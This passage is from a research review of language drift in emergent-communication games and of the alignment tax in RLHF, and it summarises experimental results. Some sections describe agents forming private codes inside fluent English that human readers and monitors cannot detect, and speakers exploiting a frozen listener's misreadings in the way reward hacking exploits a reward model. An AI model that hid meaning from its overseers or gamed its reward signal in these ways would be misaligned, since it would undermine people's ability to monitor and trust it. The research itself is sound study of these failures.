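On the translation game, training on reward alone lowered the English score from 29.4 to 14.5 and raised the German score from 15.7 to 27.1. Lu and colleagues trained the sender by passing an approximate gradient back through the receiver instead of by policy gradient. Seeded iterated learning kept the English score at 29.4 and raised the German score to 28.3. They also asked 22 people to compare translations in pairs. People who saw the French preferred the English of the sender trained with seeded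 iterated learning to the original sender's 60% of the time, while those who saw only the English preferred the original sender's 59% of the time. Neither gap was large enough to rule out chance, but people clearly rejected the English of the sender trained on reward alone.

### Mixing in human text

Another remedy keeps human text in the training itself. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, named this family of methods supervised self-play. It includes the alternating updates that Lewis and colleagues used for bargaining. In the version used on the translation game, training lowers the sum

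L = L_game + α · L_human

where L_game is the loss from the game (lower when the agents do better), L_human is the loss from predicting the human translations used before the game, and α sets the balance between them. Ouyang and colleagues later mixed pretraining text into RLHF in much the same way.

Lowe and colleagues tested when agents should see the human data, using two games in which a speaker describes an object or picture to a listener. Agents learned the human language best when they studied all the human examples before any self-play. In one small test, the examples covered only some of the words. Agents that studied them first made sensible guesses about the missing words during later self-play. Agents that started with self-play invented a code, and the human examples then corrected only the words they covered.

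Lu and colleagues ran supervised self-play on the translation game with several values of α. At α = 0.1 the agents scored 27.4 in German, but their English fell to 19.2. At α = 1 the German score was still 27.4, and the English score was 29.7, slightly better than at the start. At α = 5 the English rose to 30.8 and the German dropped to 24.6. The change from 1 to 5 shows a tax in the sense of reward given up, but the extra human text between 0.1 and 1 did not lower the German score.

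They also point out that L_human corresponds to forward KL. Reverse KL against a language model did badly in their tests. With the penalty weight they report, it made both the English and the German worse than reward alone, and other weights were no better. Reverse KL can be written as

KL(π ‖ q) = −H(π) − E[log q(m)]

where H(π) is the entropy of the sender's messages, a measure of their randomness. Lowering this KL therefore makes the messages more random as well as more fluent, and Lu and colleagues blame the randomness. When they dropped the entropy term, leaving a fluency score like the one in Lee and colleagues' game, the result was better than reward alone but still drifted more than seeded iterated learning.

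In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) then found a weakness in each of the two leading remedies. In every repetition of supervised self-play, the English held up for about 150,000 steps and then collapsed. A larger α delayed the collapse but lowered the German score. The collapse came when the gradients of the two losses began to point in opposite directions, which may have caused it. The human data came from talks and the game used captions, so the two losses trained the agents toward somewhat different English.

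Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its sender gave human translations a much lower probability than the sender trained with supervised self-play did. Its messages looked like plausible English, but the range of English it could produce had narrowed, which a fluency score on those messages cannot detect.

The combined method trains the teacher on the sum of both losses, while the student still learns only by imitation. It ended with the best English score of all the methods and had no late collapse. It gave human translations a higher probability than seeded iterated learning did, but a lower one than supervised self-play did. A run took 24 hours, compared with 17 for training on reward alone.

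### Resetting the weights

Elastic Reset, the method that Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses neither imitation nor human text. It keeps a running average of the policy's weights. If θ stands for the current weights and θ̄ for the average, then after every training step

θ̄ ← η · θ̄ + (1 − η) · θ

with η = 0.99 on the translation game. Every 23,000 steps, the policy's weights jump to the average, and the average goes back to the weights from before reward training. A jump all the way to the starting weights would throw away much of what the policy had learned, and the average is meant to lie between the two. The method can be combined with a KL penalty, and Noukhovitch and colleagues used a very small one.

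They replaced the recurrent networks with small transformers, the architecture of current language models. The table shows their results beside those of Lu and colleagues. The two teams computed BLEU differently, so only comparisons within one team's results are reliable.

| Method | Lu and colleagues: English | German | Noukhovitch and colleagues: English | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.4 | 15.7 | 36.2 | 23.8 |
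| Sender frozen | 29.4 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.8 |
| Reward only | 14.5 | 27.1 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Supervised self-play | 29.7 | 27.4 | 35.2 | 32.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 27.3 | 28.2 |
| KL penalty | – | – | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| Elastic Reset | – | – | 36.3 | 32.9 |

Elastic Reset kept the English at its starting level and lowered the German score by only 0.3 points. The reason it works is less clear. With η = 0.99, the running average depends almost entirely on the last few hundred steps, so by the formula a reset should not move the policy far back towards its starting point. The benefit may come mostly from averaging out noise in the recent weights. A version that never returned the average to the starting weights scored the same on this game, which supports that explanation. But on the film-review task described below, the full method did better than that version.

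Noukhovitch and colleagues found seeded iterated learning to be the worst method they compared, although it had been the best in its inventors' experiments. They worked with the inventors for months without reproducing the original result, and they suspect the cause is a difference in the networks' training before the game.

The second task was to continue film reviews as positively as possible. The policy was GPT-2, the reward was a classifier's sentiment score between 0 and 1, and perplexity on real reviews measured drift. Standard training with a KL penalty raised sentiment from 0.489 to 0.596 and perplexity from 32.45 to 33.45. Elastic Reset reached a sentiment score of 0.611 and a perplexity of 33.32, slightly better on both, but the differences were within the variation between runs. Without a KL penalty, Elastic Reset did about as well as the standard method did with its best penalty.

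The third task was a chatbot for technical questions, built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Its reward model was trained to predict which of two Stack Exchange answers got more upvotes.

| | Gain in reward | Perplexity on human answers | Programming problems solved at first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0 | 4.43 | 11.0% |
| KL penalty | 0.81 | 4.62 | 7.8% |
| KL penalty and Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 4.57 | 11.0% |

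The last column shows the alignment tax in Askell and colleagues' sense. Standard training lowered the score on HumanEval, a programming test, by about three percentage points, while Elastic Reset did not lower it. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the difference is about five problems.

### Plotting reward against drift

Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that a table of final scores is a poor way to compare these methods. In their results, the KL penalty beat supervised self-play by 1 point in German and lost to it by more than 4 in English, and the scores don't show which is preferable. The scores also depend on when training stops. In the translation game, every method that trained the sender improved its English at first, probably because the sender was adapting to captions, and drift began later.

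They propose a graph of drift against reward. For each level of reward that a method reaches during training, the graph shows the least drift it had at that level. One method is clearly better than another if it drifts less at every level of reward. By this test, Elastic Reset beat the alternatives on the translation game and on film reviews. On the chatbot, it was equal or slightly worse at low rewards and better at high ones, which a single pair of final scores would not have shown.

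For film reviews, the graph's reward axis used the same classifier that the policy trained against, so a policy that exploited the classifier's mistakes would have seemed to improve. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Moving the reference toward the policy also changes the distance between them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests this by making the current policy the new reference at intervals. If each round reaches its optimum, i rounds with coefficient β lead to the same policy as one round with β/i against the original reference, so total drift can keep growing. In the paper's experiments, moving the reference still worked better than lowering β on the same schedule, because the policy stayed near text that the reward model had already scored well. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a running average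 of the policy's weights as the reference.

### Several tasks for one listener

While the methods so far change the loss or the weights, *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) changed the tasks. In its strategy game, an instructor network gives an order in English, such as to build a spearman, and an executor network controls the units. The instructor could only choose among 500 orders that people had written, so its grammar could not drift, but the executor could learn to do something other than what an order meant in English.

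They first proved a result for a tiny game with two orders, "push red" and "push blue". Let e be the probability that the executor obeys an order, and let s be the probability that the instructor gives the right one. Training for reward changes s in proportion to e − ½ and e in proportion to s − ½. Suppose the executor usually obeys (e = 0.6) but the instructor usually gives the wrong order (s = 0.3). Then e falls faster than s rises, and the pair settles on a code in which "push red" means blue. The pair ends up with this reversed code whenever s + e starts below 1.

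A second instructor now shares the executor, and its task has the opposite right answers. If the two instructors start out identical, their effects on the executor cancel. Meanwhile, each instructor adjusts to the executor, which already mostly obeys, and from then on both reinforce obedience. The proof covers only agents with one adjustable parameter each.

In the strategy game, the team trained one executor with three instructors, each playing under different rules about which units beat which. When paired with an instructor trained only to imitate people, this shared executor won 61% of games, compared with 48% for an executor trained under one set of rules. The shared executor also built the wrong unit less often. The other executor had begun to build spearmen when told to build swordsmen, probably because spearmen were slightly stronger.

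Part of this advantage came from extra practice, since the shared executor had played three times as many games. When the single-task executor played the same number, it won 59% of games with the imitating instructor, almost as often as the shared executor. Under the original rules, it won 87% of games with the instructor it had trained with, compared with 77% for the shared executor and its instructor. For the same total practice, multitask training preserved the meaning of the orders slightly better but earned less reward.

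### From small translators to present models

The translation game shows, through a direct measurement that few other tasks allow, that text can decay while the reward that depends on it rises. It also shows that a fluency score can repair grammar without repairing meaning. Both results follow from what the reward does not score, so there is no obvious reason for them to depend on network size.

The amount of drift is much less certain. Training on reward alone lowered the English score by about 15 points in experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues, but by only 2.6 when Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the game with recurrent networks. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the earlier teams kept training after the German score had levelled off, which added only drift. That can't fully explain the gap, because Lee and colleagues used the German score to decide when to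 stop. The game is weak evidence about which remedy would work best on a large model, because results on the same task differ so much and seeded iterated learning's rank among the remedies changes between studies.

The setting also differs from current training. The messages were captions of about a dozen words, written by networks that made many mistakes in English before the game began. The receiver learned alongside the sender, whereas the reward model in RLHF usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so the two can't develop a code together. BLEU measures overlap in wording, so it can't detect pragmatic drift.

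A similar game is still in use. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model translate a sentence into a language with little training data and then back again. To encourage translations that preserve meaning, it rewards the model for how closely the result matches the original. But this reward, like the one in the 2019 game, does not score the middle sentence, which the same model writes and reads. The reward could therefore rise because the translations are improving or because the model has developed a private code, and determining which would again require human translations of the middle sentence.

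## An image-description game tested on human listeners

BLEU can't detect pragmatic drift, but asking people to act on the messages reveals it. Lazaridou and colleagues trained networks to describe one of two pictures to an artificial listener, then showed people the same messages and asked them to pick the picture described.

### The game

Each picture is a cartoon scene of two children, Mike and Jenny, and has about six human-written captions. The speaker sees a target picture and a distractor and sends a message. The listener converts the message and both pictures into vectors and picks the picture that best matches the message. The speaker gets a reward of 1 if the listener picks the target and −1 if it doesn't, while the listener trains on the right answer. The results below come from the difficult split, which has 1,000 pairs of pictures that look alike.

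To find out how hard the game is, Lazaridou and colleagues had people play both roles with the existing captions. When the speaker sent a random caption of the target, the listener picked correctly in 81% of 50 rounds. When the speaker saw both the target and the distractor and could choose the caption, the figure rose to 97%. An accurate description is therefore enough in most rounds, and the reward is useful if a speaker learns from it to take the distractor into account.

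They compared several artificial speakers. The plain captioner learned from pictures and captions, saw only the target and never got a reward. The reward-only speaker started with no language and had 100 arbitrary symbols to combine. Two fine-tuned speakers started as the captioner and then trained for reward, one with a KL penalty for moving away from the captioner. Multi-task speakers trained on captions and reward at the same time, much like supervised self-play in the translation game. Rerankers kept the captioner frozen and learned only to choose among its sentences.

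### Measures of drift

Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar, as in "mike is jenny on the the tent". Lazaridou and colleagues measured it with log p(m), the log-probability of the message m under a general language model that is not given the picture. A lower value means more drift.

Semantic drift means that the words no longer fit the picture. For example, one speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground. Lazaridou and colleagues measured this drift with log p(m | i), the log-probability of the message m under a model given the target picture i. They also counted how many of the message's words and three-word sequences appear in the human captions.

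Pragmatic drift is a difference between what a person takes a message to mean and what the speaker's partner takes it to mean. No language model can score this, so they used the gap

success with the trained partner − success with people

as a stand-in.

Factors other than drift affect each measure. A message's log-probability is a sum over its words, so a long message scores lower than a short one even if every word is sensible. The gap between partner and people also depends on the partner's skill. When the messages were random human captions, which can't have drifted, the trained partner scored 0.74 and people scored 0.81. The partner was worse than people at interpreting English, so even with moderate pragmatic drift it would not outscore them.

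### Success with the partner and with people

Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 human judgements for each speaker, so each human score has a standard error of about two percentage points. In the table, the captioner always picks its most probable next word, and the multi-task speaker gives the captions a weight of 0.1. The sample messages all describe the same picture.

| Speaker | Partner | People | log p(m) | log p(m \| i) | Sample message |
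|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain captioner | 0.77 | 0.78 | −8.6 | −7.7 | mike is wearing a hat |
| Reward only | 0.98 | 0.50 | – | – | (arbitrary symbols) |
| Fine-tuned, no KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | −442 | −280 | it is camping camping […] camping |
| Fine-tuned, KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 | −11.75 | −10.8 | mike is sitting on the tent |
| Multi-task | 0.94 | 0.71 | −18.1 | −19.7 | mike is jenny on the the tent |
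| Product reranker | 0.92 | 0.81 | −10.2 | −8.8 | the tent is in the tree |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.83 | 0.86 | −10.0 | −8.6 | jenny is wearing a funny hat |

The speaker trained only on reward was nearly perfect with its partner, but human listeners did no better than guessing. It had no English to drift from, so it shows what kind of language develops from reward alone.

The speaker started from English but lost it when fine-tuned without a KL penalty. Its score of −442 is partly due to length, since it repeated "camping" over and over. But even if its messages ran to 25 words, the length of the longest human caption, the score would be about −18 per word. A five-word message with the captioner's average score would get about −1.7 per word. Fine-tuning without the penalty raised success with the partner by only 0.05.

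The KL penalty fixed most of the grammar. It lowered success with the partner by 0.03, which is the tax in the sense of reward given up, and raised success with people by 0.07. People still did worse with this speaker than with the plain captioner, so skipping the reward training would have been better for human listeners. This is partly because the fine-tuned speakers, like the captioner, see only the target. They can't adapt a message to the particular distractor and can only learn which kinds of description tend to work.

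The multi-task speaker used mostly the right words but in the wrong order, so a simple word count can mislead. About 78% of its words appear in the human captions, slightly more than for the plain captioner, but only 18% of its three-word runs do, compared with 30% for the plain captioner.

A low probability isn't always a fault. People understood the noisy-channel reranker's messages better than the captioner's, even though the reranker's were less probable by both measures. "Funny hat" is a rarer phrase than "hat", but it helps a listener choose between two pictures with hats in them.

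### Training only the choice of sentence

Reranking separates strategy from wording, as the negotiation and Diplomacy agents did with a planner and a dialogue model. Here the plan is simply a choice among finished sentences:

1. Train a captioner on pictures and human captions, then freeze it.
2. For each target, sample 20 sentences from the captioner.
3. Score the sentences with a small network, the chooser, which sees both pictures.
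4. Turn the scores into probabilities, pick a sentence and send it to the listener.
5. Use the reward to update the chooser and nothing else.

Choosing among samples limits drift without any penalty, as with the rollouts in the bargaining game. With 20 samples, the KL divergence from the captioner can't exceed log 20, or about 3 nats per message.

The two rerankers in the table score sentences differently. The product reranker merges both pictures into one vector and compares it with the words of each sentence. It can also multiply the result by the captioner's probability for the sentence, though the version in the table does not. The noisy-channel reranker gives sentence s a score proportional to

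p(t | s, both pictures) · p(s | target)

The first factor is the chooser's own estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target t after reading s. The second is the captioner's probability for s. Suppose "mike is wearing a hat" has a captioner probability of 0.3 but fits both pictures, so a listener would pick the target half the time. "Jenny is wearing a funny hat" has a captioner probability of 0.2 but fits only the target, so a listener would pick it 95% of the time. The products are 0.15 and 0.19, so the more specific sentence scores higher.

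The noisy-channel reranker did better with people, although the product reranker did better with its partner. The captioner's probability does not explain this, because a product reranker that included it scored only 0.78 with people. A more likely reason is that the noisy-channel reranker compares the sentence with each picture separately, which is close to checking whether the sentence describes that picture. The product reranker can link a word to any relation between the two pictures, which makes it easier to form a code with its partner. Its use of "tree" for the ground shows that semantic drift can happen even when the captioner is frozen. The captioner sometimes produces wrong descriptions, and a reranker can learn to pick them when its partner responds well to them.

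Reranking also fails if the frozen model never generates a suitable sentence. If one sample in 20 is suitable on average, the chance that a set of 20 contains at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one in 1,000 is suitable, the chance is about 2%. Lazaridou and colleagues expect poor results with general models like GPT-2, whose samples may have little to do with the situation. Candidate quality mattered in their own game too, where replacing the captioner's samples with human captions of the target raised the product reranker's success with people from 0.81 to 0.93.

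### Private meanings for correct sentences

Human captions also allowed a cleaner test of pragmatic drift. If a speaker can send only sentences that people wrote about the target, its grammar can't decay and its statements stay true, so any drift must be in how the partner interprets them. Lazaridou and colleagues trained the product reranker with this restriction three times, letting the reward change more of the system each time.

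| Parts that the reward changes, besides the listener's language network | Partner | People | Partner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Chooser and speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Chooser and both agents' image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

The partner gained 0.08 and people lost 0.04, although every message was correct English. The human loss is only about twice its standard error, but the partner's lead grew at each step. The image networks determine which features of a picture the agents can use, and when both networks train, the agents can come to rely on features that no person would think of. Partly for this reason, Lazaridou and colleagues had kept the image networks of the rerankers and the learning listener frozen in the main experiments, so the reranker results already include that protection.

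In one test round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess, yet the partner picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence had taken on an extra meaning for the pair, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target was the darker picture. They did not test which meaning it had. A choice among five true captions is enough for such a code, since it can convey up to 2.3 bits of information and identifying one of two pictures takes only one.

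The partner's score, however high, can't show whether the speaker and listener are using a private code. Suppose the speaker swaps "tree" and "ground" in every message, and the listener swaps them back before reading. The listener's picks stay the same, so the rewards do too, but a person would misread every message containing either word. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a general version of this for a current interpretability method.

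Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced that method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model describes another model's internal state in English, and a third model tries to reconstruct the state from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstruction score does not itself require readable text. A penalty and initial training on written explanations keep the descriptions in fluent English.

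*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) also found that fluent English could carry codes. Dingeto trained small writer-reader pairs on artificial data whose true content was known. In all five standard runs, the reader came to depend on false statements. When Dingeto swapped in a reader that had not trained with the writer, the share of these coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements still had an effect after the swap, so the new reader was not simply worse. Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in one of two released pairs for larger models.

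### Freezing the listener

A code of this kind works only if the listener can learn it. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore trained another listener on human captions that shared few words with the distractor's captions, then froze its weights. A speaker that calls the ground a tree now loses reward unless the listener already makes the same mistake.

They first used the fixed listener only to judge speakers that had trained with a learning partner. For six of the nine speakers that wrote in English, its success was within two points of that of human listeners. They then retrained four speakers using the fixed listener as the source of reward.

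| Speaker | People, after training with a learning partner | People, after training with the fixed listener | Fixed listener, after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Multi-task | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Product reranker | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

People understood two of the speakers clearly better than before and the other two about equally well. But the fixed listener predicted human success less accurately once speakers trained against it. It had matched people exactly on the multi-task speaker (0.71 for both), but after the retraining it overestimated human success by 12 points. The fixed listener can't learn a code, but a speaker can still find messages that it misreads to the speaker's advantage. Reward models in RLHF have the same weakness.

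Wang, White and colleagues (2021) showed in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* that language drift can be severe. They trained speakers to describe one of three pictures of coloured shapes so that a frozen listener could pick it out. A speaker with a vocabulary of 15 relevant words succeeded in 90% of new games with the listener it had trained with, and in 80% with a different one. A speaker with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens succeeded in 94% and 36%, where guessing would give 33%. Only 1% of the tokens it used related to shapes or colours.

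Wang and colleagues traced the problem to overconfidence. The listener had never seen most of the 51,000 tokens in training, yet it made confident predictions from nonsense, which the speaker could exploit. Averaging the predictions of up to 30 separately trained listeners raised the share of relevant tokens to 48% and closed the gap between familiar and new listeners. This worked because the listeners' predictions were similar for English but differed for nonsense.

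Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, kept the partners learning but trained each agent with a growing pool of past partners and mixed in training on human captions. A private code shared with one listener is of little use to a speaker that many listeners have to understand. In games with people, these speakers came closer to the success of human speakers than speakers trained with the other methods compared. They also did almost as well with listeners from separate training runs as with their own listeners.

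Under good conditions, a single frozen listener can be enough. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) used reward to fine-tune the language weights of a captioner built on GPT-2. The frozen listener was CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs. People then picked the right image from ten similar ones 36.2% of the time using captions generated before fine-tuning, 47.6% using captions generated after it, and 42.8% using the original human captions.

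Fine-tuning lowered the captioner's BLEU score, a measure of word overlap with the human captions, from 7.3 to 3.9. This would indicate severe semantic drift if the human captions were good descriptions. That assumption was reasonable for cartoon scenes but not for this dataset, whose captions came from descriptions attached to web images. Many were of little use without the page around them. One read "digital art selected for the #", and the original captioner had learned to reproduce it exactly, while the fine-tuned captioner wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

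### Rewards for success and for brevity

Rewarding a speaker only when the listener picks the right image gives the speaker no reason to be brief. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, tested what happens when training also favours short messages. In their game, a speaker describes the same four images repeatedly to the same listener, and both can see the earlier messages and guesses. The researchers sampled four descriptions for each turn and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest successful one over longer or unsuccessful ones.

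Over a game with human listeners, this speaker's messages describing photographs became 41% shorter, while its success rose by about 15%. Messages from a speaker trained only for success became 7% longer. A speaker trained only for brevity did little better than chance with an artificial listener.

The shorter messages also depend on conventions, because a phrase that identifies an image on its fourth appearance might not have been enough on its first. These conventions form during the conversation, and people can follow them because they have already read a fuller description and seen which image it meant. The convention behind "Mike has a hat" formed during training, so a human listener had no way to learn it.

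Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, changed the length of single descriptions by changing when the listener's attention earns a reward. Their speaker was Molmo, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. In some runs the listener only pointed at an object, and in others it predicted where a person would look after each word.

| Speaker | Human success | Average words |
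|---|---|---|
| Molmo before reward training | 75.2% | 15.4 |
| Rewarded if the listener points correctly at the end | 86.0% | 18.1 |
| Rewarded if the listener points correctly at any time | 85.0% | 24.4 |
| Rewarded if the predicted gaze reaches the target at any time | 80.0% | 9.5 |
| Rewarded for each word that moves the gaze closer | 75.5% | 4.0 |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 |

The second pointing reward probably led to the longest messages because each extra word gave the listener another chance to point correctly. The word-by-word gaze reward gave no credit for words after the listener's gaze had reached the target. All the trained speakers had the same KL penalty, so it did not determine whether messages grew or shrank.

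Listeners found the target less often with every trained speaker's descriptions than with people's. One speaker averaged 2.0 words per description, fewer than people used, but its listeners found the target only 66.8% of the time. The gaze rewards removed redundant words but made more descriptions ambiguous. For a bowl of sauce at the lower left of one image, people wrote "bowl on bottom left", while the speaker trained with the word-by-word gaze reward wrote "Bottom-left".

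## InstructGPT and losses on other tasks

Unlike the speakers in the image games, which had a single task, a general language model has many. Training it to please people on some tasks can make it worse at others, even if its English stays fluent, and "alignment tax" originally referred to this loss.

### From a worry to a measurement

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the term "alignment tax" to this literature. Besides the Python tests, they used Lambada, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage. Their prompt of sample conversations lowered the score slightly at every model size, though changes in the test's formatting affected it far more. They warned that stronger methods might reduce performance more than a prompt did.

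Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI then measured the cost of RLHF on GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters. They cared about the tax partly because developers might not adopt an alignment method that made models less capable. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, went through three stages:

1. Contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts.
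2. Contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their choices.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote replies to 31,000 prompts from customers, and reinforcement learning raised the reward model's scores for them, with a KL penalty.

The table shows the largest model's scores out of 100 on four public tests. Each prompt included a few solved examples. The third column of scores is for the model trained with reinforcement learning as described above, and the last is for a version with the remedy described below.

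| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | With pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Some of the apparent loss is probably a change in how the model answers. DROP compares the words of a reply with a short target such as "25 to 44". By plain word overlap, "People aged 25 to 44" is right but scores only 75 out of 100. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8 when the prompt had no solved examples, but didn't lower it when the prompt included them, so the model could still answer the questions. But after reinforcement learning, the model scored 7.5 points below GPT-3 even with the examples.

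### Mixing pretraining text into the reward training

The remedy was to keep training on the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from. Using π for the policy and ρ for the fine-tuned reference, training maximises

E[r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))] + γ · E[log π(z)]

The first average is over customers' prompts x and the policy's own replies y. It contains the reward model's score, r(x, y), and the usual KL penalty, weighted by β. The second average is over passages z drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data. It rises as the policy gives those passages higher probability, and γ sets its weight. Supervised self-play had earlier combined a game with human translations in the same way.

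Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. They used eight pretraining examples for every reply the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. The mix removed the loss on SQuAD and most of the loss on DROP and translation (last column of the table).

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" compares mixing pretraining text into the reward training with raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. When γ, the weight on the pretraining text, was 20 or more, the scores on SQuAD and DROP recovered and the reward fell only a little. Without pretraining text, raising β as far as 2.0, a hundred times its normal value, sharply reduced the reward and still didn't fully restore the scores.

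One reason is that a KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference, including the reference's weaknesses. If fine-tuning has already cost a model five points in translation, staying close to the fine-tuned model can't be expected to bring them back. (The reference in these runs had seen some pretraining text during fine-tuning, so it may have lost less than the fine-tuned model in the table.)

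That can't be the whole explanation, because Ouyang and colleagues also used the original GPT-3 as the reference and got similar results. They credit the pretraining data. The penalty measures distance only on customers' prompts, so it does not directly discourage the policy from handling an encyclopedia passage differently. The pretraining text covers far more kinds of writing, and training on it acts to reduce the forward KL divergence.

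The KL penalty was still useful with the pretraining mix in place. People rated the replies best when the penalty's coefficient, β, was between 0.01 and 0.02, and poorly when it was 0 or 2.

### Averaging the weights from before and after

Few developers outside the company that built a model can get its pretraining data. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested a remedy that doesn't need it. If θ₀ stands for the weights before RLHF and θ for the weights after, the averaged model is

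θ_α = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a working model without further training. Plotting each model's reward against its score on other tasks gives a trade-off curve, with the old model at one end and the new one at the other.

On OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, reading and translation scores fell steadily as the reward rose, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and task scores than nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early and penalising changes to the weights, and was clearly better than a KL penalty at three strengths. Replaying pretraining text did better than averaging on reading but worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed text, about 0.03% of the pretraining data, was too small a sample to cover every ability.

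They recommend α = 0.2, which as the formula is written gives the new weights a fifth of the total. In their tests, this reduced the alignment tax without lowering the reward. They attribute this to the two models relying on partly different features of the text, which averaging combines. The benefit should be greatest in the early layers, where both kinds of task need similar information about words. Averaging only the first 8 of the 26 layers did raise both the reward and the task scores.

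A version with a separate α for each third of the network also improved Zephyr-7B-β, an already released chat model. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2.

The "before" model had already been trained to follow instructions, so averaging cannot directly restore what was lost in that earlier stage. Lin and colleagues also measure the tax relative to that model, whereas Ouyang and colleagues measure it relative to GPT-3. The two methods could therefore give very different taxes for the same final model.

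### Recent measurements

The GPT-3 scores are dated, and measurements from 2026 range from a clear loss to almost none. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clear loss for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose average on five tests fell from 76.9 to 71.5 after training on people's preferences for helpful answers. The largest drops were in following precise instructions (80.6 to 70.7) and school mathematics (84.9 to 76.3). Training on a random subset of the preferences gave 84% of the gain in alignment with 39% of the loss, so most of the loss came with the last 16% of the gain.

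An average can hide a severe loss on one task. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on preferences about financial filings, with an extra term for imitating good answers. The model's score fell by only 0.55 points on extracting information and 3.5 on writing structured data, but by 30 on a routing task. Much of that loss came while the output format was temporarily broken during training, so some of it may again reflect formatting.

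*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) found little or no tax in most cases. It applied six alignment methods to each of two 3-billion-parameter models, whose average scores over eight kinds of task started at 4.84 and 6.33. In eleven of the twelve runs, the average changed by less than 0.3. In the twelfth, it fell from 6.33 to 2.12. The same method caused no such drop in the other model, so a method's tax can depend on the model.

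Some researchers now use "alignment tax" to mean a loss of variety in a model's answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each question and counted how often all ten meant roughly the same thing. For Qwen3-14B, this happened on 1% of questions before alignment and 28.5% after. For Tulu-3, an openly documented model that also went through preference training and RLVR, it happened on only 0.5% of questions. A model can lose variety without getting any test question wrong, so variety has to be measured separately from accuracy.

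### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

The tests above mostly concern training on preferences. When a model is taught a new skill, reinforcement learning may harm its other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Their reinforcement learning runs rewarded correct answers and used no KL penalty. Across dozens of settings, these runs raised the score on the new task while scores on six unrelated tests barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only when scores on the unrelated tests fell substantially.

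Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning being on-policy, meaning that the model learns from replies it currently writes. Suppose a network is given a handwritten 4 and any even digit counts as correct. It starts with probability 0.4 on "4", 0.1 on "8" and 0.5 on odd digits. Rewarding its own correct answers can lead to 0.8 on "4" and 0.2 on "8". This keeps their original ratio and is a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the starting distribution. Supervised examples that always use the label "8" are just as correct, but training on them moves the network 2.3 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with a reward of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct policy nearest to the starting one.

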